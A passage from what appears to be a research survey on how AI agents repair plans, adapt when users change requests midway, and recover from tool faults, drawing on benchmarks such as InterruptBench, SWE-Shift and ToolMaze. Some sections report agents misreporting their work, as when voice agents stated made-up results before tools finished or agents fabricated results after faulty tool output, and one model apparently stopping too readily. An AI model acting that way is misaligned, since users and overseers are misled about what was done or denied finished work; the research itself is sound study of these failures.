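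SHOPFixer records which steps depend on which, so it can jump back to an earlier choice that caused the problem. Keeping this record takes extra work, and IPyHOPPER was generally faster on simple problems. But on the last and largest of 20 problems about planetary rovers, SHOPFixer repaired every plan, while IPyHOPPER repaired only 36%. Of IPyHOPPER's 97 failures on the rover problems, 78 were timeouts under the same 300-second limit used in the travel experiment.

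The methods also differ in what counts as a repair. IPyHOPPER requires only that the agent can carry out each action, while SHOPFixer also checks the conditions attached to the larger tasks. For example, suppose a plan includes walking from the station to the hotel, an option meant only for dry weather. If it starts to rain, IPyHOPPER could keep the walk because walking is still possible, but SHOPFixer would look for another way to get there. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER's definition permits every repair that SHOPFixer's does, and some that SHOPFixer's does not.

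REWRITE comes closest to replanning. It builds a complete new plan that must begin with exactly the actions the agent has already taken. The whole sequence must be one that the planner's procedures could have produced from the start.

This rules out some obvious repairs. In one case, a satellite calibrates an instrument and turns it towards its target, but the instrument then loses its calibration. The only procedure available is to calibrate and then observe, so no permitted plan contains two calibrations without an observation between them. REWRITE reports that no repair exists, while the other two methods calibrate the instrument again. A travel-booking agent bound by the same rule couldn't replace a cancelled flight if its procedures allowed only one ticket purchase per trip.

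REWRITE was usually the slowest of the three, but this is weak evidence against replanning in general. Unlike an ordinary replanner, which starts from the current situation, REWRITE has to find a plan that reproduces the past. Its designers also hadn't yet tried to make it efficient, and Zaidins and colleagues advise taking its speed results "with a large grain of salt".

### A factory with a broken machine

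*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) compared repair with replanning in factory scheduling by simulating a machine breakdown in six schedules. One method repaired the affected region, while the other recomputed all the work from the breakdown onwards. Both produced a workable schedule every time.

Local repair changed an average of 7.2 operations and affected 1.8 jobs. Recomputing changed 59.8 operations and affected all eight jobs, but it also made the schedules much shorter. To weigh these results against each other, Chang and Geng used a formula in which a lower total is better:

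total = change in schedule length + operations changed + 5 × jobs affected + unfinished operations moved + 10 × changes to machine sequences

Local repair lengthened the schedules by an average of 9.5 and incurred penalties of 48.5 for disrupting them, for a total of 58.0. Recomputing averaged a total of 161.8. Local repair's lower total depends on the penalties, which the researchers chose. Without them, recomputing would have done better because its schedules were shorter. A factory that could easily rearrange its work would have good reason to prefer recomputing.

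This comparison used no language models. In a separate pilot, the researchers asked versions of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek to respond to disruptions partway through a job, and a program checked whether each response respected finished work and kept any repair small. The program rejected 16 of the 40 responses, including one whose repair extended further than the rules allowed, so a language model asked for a local repair may not make one.

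### Studies that test only repair

These three experiments are few compared with the number of systems built around local repair, such as *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) and *GraSP* (2026), which aim to change only the affected part of a task graph. Several other experiments give some evidence about how well repair works but don't compare it with replanning.

*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair method for teams of agents on 9,000 tasks. The method keeps results that have passed its checks and redoes or adds only the work still needed. It completed 84.8% of the tasks correctly, compared with 58.2% for a method that returned to an earlier state and reran the later steps, and it used 13% fewer tokens. This is good evidence for keeping sound work, but a replanning agent can keep that work too.

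*Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of language model on the same repair task. Most language models write from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model can fill a gap using the text on both sides. Without special training, the diffusion model DreamReasoner-8B repaired 53.7% of the plans on travel and scheduling problems, and the conventional model Qwen3-8B repaired 27.0%. After training on household and crafting tasks, the two kinds of model performed about equally well on those tasks. A poor result for repair may therefore partly reflect the choice of model.

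*TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) also studied disrupted travel plans. Its benchmark contains 1,000 trips of three, five or seven days, half for travellers who accept changes easily and half for travellers who want as few as possible. The 2025 preprint tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, all much older than the models in the travel experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Karmakar and colleagues prompted the models to change each plan as little as possible, so the results can't show whether a new plan would have been better.

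Given that request, Qwen changed the sequence of places visited on three-day trips about five times as much as GPT-4o, measured by the number of edits needed to turn the original sequence into the revised one. Yet almost the same share of their revised trips passed every check, 30.0% for Qwen and 29.4% for GPT-4o, so staying closer to the original plan gave GPT-4o no advantage in producing a valid one.

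Karmakar and colleagues conclude that models handle disruptions less well as trips get longer, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o dealt with 89.5% of disruptions on three-day trips and 79.8% on seven-day trips, but its plans passed every check most often on five-day trips.

Human reviewers also found repairs that replaced the disrupted item without solving the problem. In one case, darkness ruled out a 6 p.m. tour of underground gardens, and the model replaced it with a zoo visit at 7.30 p.m., when it would still be dark.

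## What happens when the user changes the request midway?

In the travel experiments, bookings disappeared but the traveller still wanted the same trip. When the traveller changes the request, the agent also has to work out which of its finished steps served only the old request. Agents often acknowledge the change but keep using something left over from before it. In the main test on web tasks, even the best model met the updated request just over half the time.

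Zhang and colleagues, who design servers for interruptible agents, describe a coding agent that is changing an API, the interface through which other programs use a piece of software. Partway through, the user asks it to keep the interface and change only the code behind it. The old plan is now obsolete, but what the agent has read about the project is still useful. The agent would do the wrong job if it resumed the old plan, and would have to read the project again if it restarted.

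### A web task that changes partway

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench to measure how well agents handle requests that change midway. It uses 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. Claude Opus 4.5, which is also one of the models tested, rewrote each task as a flawed opening request and a later message that corrects it by adding a missing detail, revising a mistake or retracting an unnecessary condition. Together, the two messages always specify the original task, so the original answer key still applies.

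The researchers first let the agent carry out the opening request to the end and count its actions. They then replay the first 60% of those actions and insert the user's message. The agent continues from there, with the web pages as the replayed actions left them. For comparison, they also score the first run, in which the agent never received the message, against the final request.

The table gives the share of tasks completed without the message, then with it:

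| Model | Additions | Revisions | Retractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The study's appendix swaps two outcome labels for revisions and retractions, so these percentages follow the definitions in its main text, which match its charts.

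An agent that doesn't receive the message changing the request almost never satisfies the revised request, because it is looking for the wrong thing. Missing a retraction matters less, because the agent may still find a suitable result. For example, if the user no longer requires a direct flight, an agent that still insists on one may find the right flight anyway.

Most successes came within ten actions of the message, and an agent that had not adapted by then seldom did so later. On additions, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Sonnet went from roughly 40% to 44%, and Haiku from 33% to 38%.

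Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus did better with late messages, completing 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%, and Qwen3 from 32% to 28%. They conclude that larger models are better at correcting a course they have already taken. The evidence is weak, because several rows of the results are identical for different models, apparently by mistake.

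Another test spread the missing information over three messages. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. These figures are not comparable with the single-message results, where one message supplied everything. After one message out of three, an agent still lacks part of the request, so the rise mainly shows that agents do better when they know more of what the user wants. DeepSeek's rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three, a difference of one task.

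### Did the agents reuse their work or start again?

Zou and colleagues compared each task's run with the message to its run without it. On additions, Opus succeeded in both runs on 21 tasks, only with the message on 70, only without it on one, and in neither on 73.

They then compared how many actions and tokens the paired runs used. On additions, the average number of actions barely differed. With the message, the change ranged from 1.0 fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The number of tokens varied much more. Qwen3 produced an average of 38 extra tokens, while Haiku produced 1,699 extra, an increase of 44%.

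Most of the extra tokens went to tasks that failed with or without the message, which account for about 93% of the net increase for Haiku and about 90% for Sonnet. Sonnet used more extra tokens per task, 8,584 each, on the four tasks it completed only without the message. Together these four equal about 31% of its net increase, though savings on the tasks it completed with the message offset about two-thirds of that.

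When both runs succeeded, the message added few actions or tokens, and often saved some. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that agents often reuse their earlier progress. Comparing the runs can't establish that, because the agents were working on different requests. The researchers didn't give any agent the complete request at the start, which would have shown how much work a restart takes. They would also have needed to record which earlier steps the interrupted agent repeated.

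The averages may even suggest that Opus started again after additions rather than reusing earlier work. On retractions, it took 20.2 actions without the message and 12.1 with it. But 12.1 is 60% of 20.2, so Opus would already have taken that many actions before the message arrived. The count for interrupted runs therefore seems to include only the actions after the message. If the same is true of additions, then on tasks where both runs succeeded, Opus took only about two fewer actions after the message than in its whole first run.

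### The old starting point stays in the form

One of the map tasks shows that an agent can take in a change without acting on it. The user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is quicker, and by how much. The agent opens the directions page, enters a starting point in the city centre and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the journey should start from Randyland, an art museum elsewhere in the city.

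In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the form. It reads the walking and driving times off the page and correctly reports the difference, but for the old route. In the successful run, the agent replaces the starting point, has the site recalculate the routes, and then compares the times.

The failed agent resumed with an outdated assumption about the starting point. In a dependency graph like Tewari's, the route depends on the starting point, both travel times depend on the route, and the answer depends on both times. The new message changed the starting point, but the agent treated it as a change to the wording of the answer.

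An agent's assumption can also go out of date without any message from the user. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent reads a shop's settings and finds that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order doesn't qualify. The old threshold is still in its conversation, and nothing marks it as out of date.

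A stale assumption could do much more damage than InterruptBench measures. Zou and colleagues treat all the agent's earlier progress as still valid, so they did not test a case like that of the traveller who corrects Lisbon to Porto after the agent has paid for the flight. Every message in the benchmark also supplied information the task needed, so the agent never had reason to question or ignore one.

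Part of the difficulty is working out what the user now wants. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, isolate this by having users change their requests before the agent starts work. They tested eight models on 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it received the final request in one message, but only 18% when it had to follow a conversation with many corrections and withdrawals. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%.

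Conversation length explains little of the drop in scores when the user changes the request. In a control with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers gave the final request at the start, then added turns that didn't change it until the conversation was as long as the ones with changes. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation with changes.

Summarizing the conversation didn't reliably help either, because a summary can preserve both an old value and its replacement. A program that kept an explicit list of current requirements and removed conclusions based on withdrawn requirements raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Simple recaps with a similar token budget did about as well. Giving the agent a perfect list raised the score only to 0.549, so the old conversation apparently still interfered.

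In a separate test where the agent used tools, the loss appeared only in partial-credit scores, and it disappeared when the user restated the whole final request at the end. This test used one model, but it suggests that users who change a detail may get better results by restating the full request than by sending only the correction.

A user can also tell the agent how much of its work is still valid. In an example from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user asks for research findings in a different order while the agent is still working. The handbook recommends adding "no need to restart", because an ambiguous message can lead an agent to discard completed work. This practical advice does not come from an experiment.

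### Updates that arrive while the model is thinking

A message can also arrive before the model has chosen its next action. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) altered mathematics and programming problems, let a model reason about the altered version, and then inserted a correction into its chain of thought to restore the original problem. The main tests used the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

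Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and late corrections did the most harm. A common cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and continues its original reasoning. In one programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction changes the minimum to 1. The model writes that this contradicts the original statement and alternates between the two versions, even though its standing instructions told it to expect updates. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and much less common in GPT-OSS than in the other two models.

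The researchers reduced the problem by adding a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that it had verified the update came from the user. This restored accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only narrowed the gap on competition mathematics and programming. Sending the correction as an ordinary new user message worked slightly less well, but better than inserting the correction without the added sentences.

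This experiment comes closer than InterruptBench to comparing resumption with a restart. A model that restarts when a correction arrives 90% of the way through will do about 190% of the original reasoning in total. With the added sentences, GPT-OSS never exceeded 110% on programming problems, and its accuracy stayed about the same however late the correction came. In most other cases, continuing also took less reasoning than a restart would have.

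The restored problem is the same as the original, so the model's normal accuracy is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy after a restart. By that measure, continuing was as accurate as restarting on the easier mathematics problems but less accurate on the hard ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested requests that changed only how soon the user wanted an answer. When told to hurry, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, a failure the researchers call "panic". On harder problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the researchers cut off the reasoning early, some models continued it inside the answer, which could be ten times as long as usual.

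The makers of most commercial models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning, so these results may not apply to them.

### When the user edits the code

Users can also change the work itself. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, found that users had changed the code in 59% of the sessions in a collection of real conversations with coding agents. To test how agents respond, they had a simulated user make plausible but wrong edits near where the agent was working. Each edit changed about seven lines and stopped the standard solution from working. The simulated user told the agent about each edit.

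Across nine models, the share of software issues resolved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Harmless edits lowered the average by only 0.1 points across seven of the models, so the interruption itself was not the problem. Telling the agent about a harmful edit did not reliably help.

Tan and colleagues examined failed runs on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still there at the end. Opus 4.8 left that code in place in only 17.2% of its failures, but often replaced it with another wrong fix. On longer tasks, the scores of the two strongest models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, didn't fall on 25 tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. On 25 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%.

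In this experiment, an agent does best if it overrides the user, because every harmful edit is wrong by design. A real user's edit might be correct, or might be the only sign that the user has changed their mind. An agent that learned to undo such edits could do well on the benchmark but infuriate the people who work with it.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the opposite mistake. While GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug, a collaborator added a function to the project. The agent used the function at first but removed it while finishing the fix, and all 39 of the original tests still passed.

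SWE-Shift tests newer models than the other benchmarks do, on changes that include user edits, newly revealed constraints and revised goals. The researchers save the agent's state partway through a task, then continue from it once without a change and once with one. Because both continuations share the same history, comparing them separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task better than comparing two independent runs would.

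GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62% to 18%, and all 15 other systems also did worse after a change. Users account for only part of this fall, since the benchmark also includes changes to tools and outdated evidence. The changed continuations may also have to pass extra checks, such as whether earlier work has survived, so part of the fall may reflect a stricter test.

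Scores depended heavily on the type of change. Huang and colleagues give an agent credit if it succeeds in both continuations or finishes before the change arrives. On this measure, Fable 5.1 scored 61% when a user had edited the code but only 16% when a hidden constraint emerged. On hidden constraints, GPT-6 Astra scored 15% and 13 of the 17 systems scored zero.

In SWE-Shift, late changes hurt the strongest models most. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 points lower on changes at the last three of nine positions than on those at the first three, and Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower. In InterruptBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with late messages, possibly because those messages were meant to leave earlier progress valid, whereas changes in SWE-Shift can invalidate some of it. If so, doing more work before the change helps only when that work is still usable.

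### Going back to the first task

Sometimes the user keeps the original request but wants something else done first. Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated agents navigating indoor scenes. An agent might be on its way to a refrigerator, with a book to find next, when it receives an urgent instruction to go to the cabinets. It completes both trips before looking for the book. Each step counts as a success if the agent stops within 25 centimetres of a valid viewpoint.

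On all three datasets, MTU3D, an existing navigation system, did at least as well on the first step after returning from a single interruption as it did overall. On one of them, it completed 56.1% of these steps and 49.6% of all steps. Liu and colleagues trained another system, PIFR-Rank, with extra weight on decisions made after a return. On the same dataset, its overall success rate was higher than MTU3D's, at 51.7%, but it completed only 49.0% of the steps after a return. A system can therefore have a higher overall success rate and still be worse at resuming the original task.

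Further interruptions had no consistent effect. When two urgent tasks interrupted the same sequence, PIFR-Rank's success rate fell between the first return and the second on two datasets (from 53.8% to 38.7% and from 32.5% to 17.5%) but rose on the third (from 44% to 66%). When one urgent task interrupted another, the agent on one dataset succeeded in 1.9% of its returns to the first urgent task, compared with 24.5% of its returns to the original sequence.

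The test makes resuming easier by repeating the agent's next instruction when it returns. The agent still has to find the book from its new position but doesn't have to remember that it was looking for it.

A coding agent in *Switch-SWE* must remember earlier requirements and partial progress from a conversation that also covers four other tasks. Seven agents had an average solve rate on the main tasks 11.5 percentage points lower than in matched sessions without task switching, and they spent more. They often confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had done.

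Voice agents have to remember both what they have done and what the user has heard. In an example from *IHBench*, an agent is explaining which documents an insurance claim requires when the user cuts in to say that an address given earlier was for work, not home. The agent should stop, correct the address and continue the explanation without repeating what the user already knows. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) reports that many tests check whether an agent stops speaking when interrupted, but few check the state of the task afterwards.

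He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Joi-Bench-Task*. In one set of tests, a simulated user made five requests, then added a sixth, withdrew one or asked for one result first while the agent was working. In another, the user interrupted the agent as it reported its results, with a request to pause or a question. Each percentage in the table is based on 20 cases, so one case accounts for five percentage points.

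| Agent | Reported every result, no change | Reported every result after an addition | Left out the withdrawn result | Gave the urgent result first | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 90% | 55% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 85% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 85% | 65% | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80% | 50% | 85% | 35% | 95% | 55% |
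| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60% | 50% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 70% |

The agents usually handled an added request but often left out the result of an earlier one. Grok, Gemini and GPT Realtime 1.5 reported the added result every time, but reported all six results in only 50% to 75% of cases. Some drop is expected because there were six results to report instead of five. After a change, Grok and Gemini also sometimes reported made-up results for other requests, occasionally before the tools had finished running.

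All five agents had more trouble resuming after a question than after a pause, although each answered the question and had instructions to return to its report. According to He and colleagues, this may be because a pause makes it clearer that the user wants the agent to continue, whereas a question gives the agent a new goal to pursue first.

Agents that resumed could still leave things out. Gemini returned to its report after 90% of pauses but omitted 43% of the items. One difficulty is that the agent sends speech to the user's device faster than the device plays it. If the agent counts everything it has sent as heard, it resumes too far ahead and skips the speech that hadn't played when the user spoke.

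## Can agents tell a passing fault from a broken plan?

When a tool fails, the agent has to work out what the failure means, whereas a user who changes a request tells the agent what has changed. If a booking site is overloaded for a few seconds, the agent should retry and keep its plan. If the site has closed for good, the agent needs another way to book. If nobody sells tickets to the conference city any more, the agent should stop and tell the traveller.

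An agent that mistakes a permanent fault for a temporary one can keep retrying until it runs out of steps. If it makes the opposite mistake, it replaces a sound plan or gives up on a task that one more call would have finished. Capping the number of replans limits the damage but doesn't help the agent identify the fault. In Tewari's model, the value of a check depends on how much it could improve the agent's choice, and here the choices of retrying, replanning and giving up are very different.

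An agent has little evidence for telling a passing fault from a broken plan. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation. That text may be a clear error code, but a timeout can occur even when the action succeeded, so *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the outcome before any retry. A tool can also return a wrong answer in the right format, with no error.

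### Four kinds of fault

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, ToolMaze, that tests these cases separately. It uses 270 simulated tools and four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | The service is unavailable on the first call | Retry |
| Visible, permanent | The tool no longer exists | Take another route, or stop if there is none |
| Hidden, temporary | The first call returns a negative price | Notice the error and retry |
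| Hidden, permanent | Every call returns a negative price | Notice the error, then take another route or stop |

The 400 base tasks cover four shapes of dependency graph, with 100 tasks for each. The simplest is a single chain of about five steps with no alternatives. In the second, one step has an equivalent substitute. In the third, the agent may have to replace one group of steps with another. The fourth combines several such choices and averages 11 steps. Running each task without a fault and with each kind of fault gives 2,000 test cases.

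If several tools can do the same job, the fault occurs in whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The researchers designed the hidden faults so that an agent could detect them with common sense. For example, a tool might return Tokyo's weather for Beijing, or a record whose update date is earlier than its creation date.

Some benchmarks make hidden faults harder to detect. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), corrupted tool output caused the largest drop in performance for every model tested. But a person reviewed 60 cases in which evidence was missing and found that the correct answer was at least partly recoverable from the tool's output in only 68% of them. Some of those failures therefore can't be blamed on the agent.

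### Scoring a recovery

ToolMaze's recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs in which the agent recovered ÷ runs in which it met the fault

Retrying after a temporary fault, taking another route, and stopping when no route is left all count as recovery. An agent can recover from the fault and still fail the task later.

Recovery cost measures wasted effort. If the agent completes the task, the cost of the run is:

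recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed after the fault ÷ calls the agent made after the fault)

Suppose a flight search fails temporarily and the agent could finish the task in four more calls (a retry and three further steps). If it tries several other sites first and takes ten calls, the penalty is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The penalty would be 0 if it took only four calls, and 1 if it never completed the task.

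The average cost can be misleading because runs that never reached the faulty tool count as zero, the best possible score. On single-chain tasks with a hidden permanent fault and no warning, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1 each succeeded in one run out of 100, but Qwen's average cost was 0.79 and GLM's was 0.92. The published figures imply that Qwen appears more efficient only because 20 of its runs never reached the faulty tool, compared with seven of GLM's.

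### Which faults did the agents handle?

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with and without a warning in the prompt. The warning told the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data, asked it to check whether results made sense, and told it to stop and report if no tool could complete a required step. With this warning, the mean recovery rates were:

| | Visible fault | Hidden fault |
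|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Hiding the fault lowered recovery by 54 percentage points for temporary faults and 21 for permanent ones, an average of 37. Agents already did badly on permanent faults when the fault was visible, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that agents handled hidden ones well.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no faults. With faults, it completed an average of 22%, or 42% when the prompt warned it about them. On visible temporary faults, the warning raised its success rate from 49% to 75.5%, almost as high as without faults. Sonnet could therefore handle these faults but often didn't until the prompt mentioned them. The warning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro even more on hidden temporary faults, raising its recovery rate from 8% to 55%.

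According to their description, the researchers used the warning only in runs with faults, so the results don't show how often a warned agent would reject good data or retry a call that had worked.

Models with similar averages can also make opposite mistakes. With the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered from 86% of visible permanent faults in single chains, where the correct response was to stop, but from only 5% when it had to replace one group of steps with another. Sonnet's rates were 26% and 35%, respectively. This suggests that GPT-5.5 stopped too readily, while Sonnet often continued when it should have stopped. Without the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered from 11% of the faults that required a new group of steps, so the warning may have made it give up more often.

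An agent can detect a fault and still respond wrongly. In one single-chain task, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data. The model detected the corruption but called the next tool when it should not have.

### Does recovery lag behind as models grow?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success. For six open-weight models, they fitted a straight line to each measure against the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In the fitted lines, success without faults rises by 17.85 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and recovery rises by 4.88.

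Six data points are too few to establish such a precise ratio, and the models differ in training as well as size. Three of the models come from the Qwen family. The smallest of these, with 27 billion parameters, did at least as well without faults as the largest, with 397 billion. With the warning, both recovered from about 35% of faults. The upward slope in ordinary success therefore comes mainly from differences between Qwen and other companies' models. The Qwen models also differ in more than size, because the smallest belongs to a newer generation.

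*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test by comparing models of different sizes within the same generation, using two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. Larger models generally answered more questions, but models of every size did worse when a function failed. This supports the broader claim that size alone doesn't make agents resilient, but it doesn't support the figure of 3.66.

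### Knowing that a tool has failed may not be enough

Wang and colleagues' benchmark makes it easy for an agent to tell a passing fault from a broken plan. It has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions that an agent can search for and call. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions, one using a single function and another combining several. The researchers disable the first relevant function the agent tries, and the agent receives an error message with an instruction to try a different one. The task always remains solvable.

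| Model | Correct without failures | Correct with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

The models are old, but the experiment helps separate diagnosing a fault from finding a way around it. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen only the three functions it needed, disabling one reduced performance only slightly. The agents had trouble finding the alternative even when told to look for one.

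Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents would give up when the only functions left to them couldn't answer the question. Llama 3.3 often stopped before reaching its turn limit, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found a similar problem with hidden faults. Their program learns simple rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. If a tool's output breaks a rule, the program leaves the output unchanged but adds a note describing the problem and listing tools that might help. The agent then decides what to do.

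They tested the program on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, using two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7. The agents completed 10.9% of tasks without the notes and 28.1% with them. The prompt warned about faults in both conditions. In further tests, notes without the list of tools produced no gain, and a general caution worked as well as a precise description of the fault. Listing the other tools an agent can try may therefore help it more than describing the fault exactly.

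The program also has to recognize the fault. In a separate check on difficult ToolMaze tasks, it flagged about 80% of hidden faults and 1.4% of sound results. When faults were based on reports of real incidents, it detected only 46% of those that didn't match patterns it had learned, and the notes didn't improve task completion.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) helps explain why checking tool outputs early matters. In its tests, agents accepted faulty data before any retry and then made up results, so limiting retries would not prevent the problem. Adding a second language model to check the tool outputs and tell the agent what to correct reduced it.

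### Misreading a changed world

A tool can also reject a request because the world has changed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is buying the cheapest flight when the prices change. The ticketing tool still works, but the agent has to check the new prices and choose again.

STT-Arena contains 227 tasks in which conditions change at a set point, such as time windows expiring, routes becoming blocked, or failures spreading from one part of a task to another. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent must recognize this and tell the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35.4% of the tasks, the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 32.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini on 12.9%.

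Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that misdiagnosis was a recurring cause of failure. Some agents mistook a policy restriction for an incorrect parameter, or treated a sign that the task was impossible as an obstacle they could overcome. Others kept calling the same tools with nearly the same inputs, as if nothing had changed. Some adapted correctly but didn't check the result. For example, one agent moved resources to where they were needed but didn't notice that they still fell short of demand.

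The changes account for part of the difficulty. When the researchers removed them and adjusted the success criteria, all four models they compared scored higher, and the models' ranking changed considerably. A model's score in a stable environment is therefore a poor guide to how well it will replan. Giving models more attempts helped, but the best model still scored below 50% even when one success in eight attempts was enough, and an agent making real bookings wouldn't have eight independent attempts.

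### How wording can change the response

An agent learns about failures through text, so details of that text can affect what it does. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this on requests that had timed out. Some services let an agent attach a label called an idempotency key to a request. If the agent retries with the same key, the service can recognize the repeat and avoid acting twice.

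The researchers gave the models a valid key and an irrelevant extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly all 40 times.

The order of the options still affected Terra's choices. When information about the service was incomplete, Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often if retrying was listed first. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks. Liu, Liu and Lu don't judge whether retrying was better in these cases, but the order of the options gives no information about the fault.

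The newer models in SWE-Shift also did worse after mid-task changes, but the benchmark's overall scores don't show how well the models distinguish temporary from permanent faults.

### Training agents to recover

Most training examples for tool use show tasks going well. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples that included failures and recoveries. They inserted errors into records of tool use and had GPT-5 write suitable responses, such as retrying, switching tools or stopping. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the response recommended for it.

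On the main test, Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate rose from 22% to 80%, and Gemma 3 12B's from 24% to 90%. Without the stored failures, the trained Llama model recovered from 49% of errors and the trained Gemma model from 61%, so both the training and the lookup helped. But GPT-5 wrote the training responses, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly measure how closely the models learned to match GPT-5's standard for a good recovery.

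An agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed set of examples can go out of date. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, address this by training a model on its own latest errors:

1. The model attempts a task and makes a faulty tool call.
2. Another model writes a realistic error message without revealing the answer.
3. The model makes several new attempts from that point.
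4. Training strengthens the attempts that score better than the others.

In a test of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 42.75% of tasks when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 46.75% when trained with Fission-GRPO, which also raised its recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points. Fission-GRPO still did better when both versions received the same number of updates, so extra training doesn't fully explain the gain. Its success rate was 44.0% when every error produced the same generic message, so specific feedback accounted for most of the improvement.

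In one file-handling task, the untrained model repeated an invalid command until the conversation broke down. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made up an option. The one trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the missing file before trying again. These errors were in the agent's own calls, so the results don't show that it would recognize a broken service or a false reading.

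In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose between retrying, switching tools and stopping. They point out that random faults are a poor test of this choice, because an agent that always retries looks competent whenever the fault clears. Their system sets in advance whether the original tool will work, only an alternative will work, or the task is impossible.

They also wrote a recovery guide for the agent to consult. It lists alternative tools and rules for retrying and stopping, along with how often earlier runs recovered from each error. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 402 customer-service tasks it hadn't trained on, with only the standard tools available:

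| Version | Success with faults |
|---|---|
| No training or guide | 20.1% |
| Training only | 26.4% |
| Guide only | 36.9% |
| Training and guide | 40.8% |

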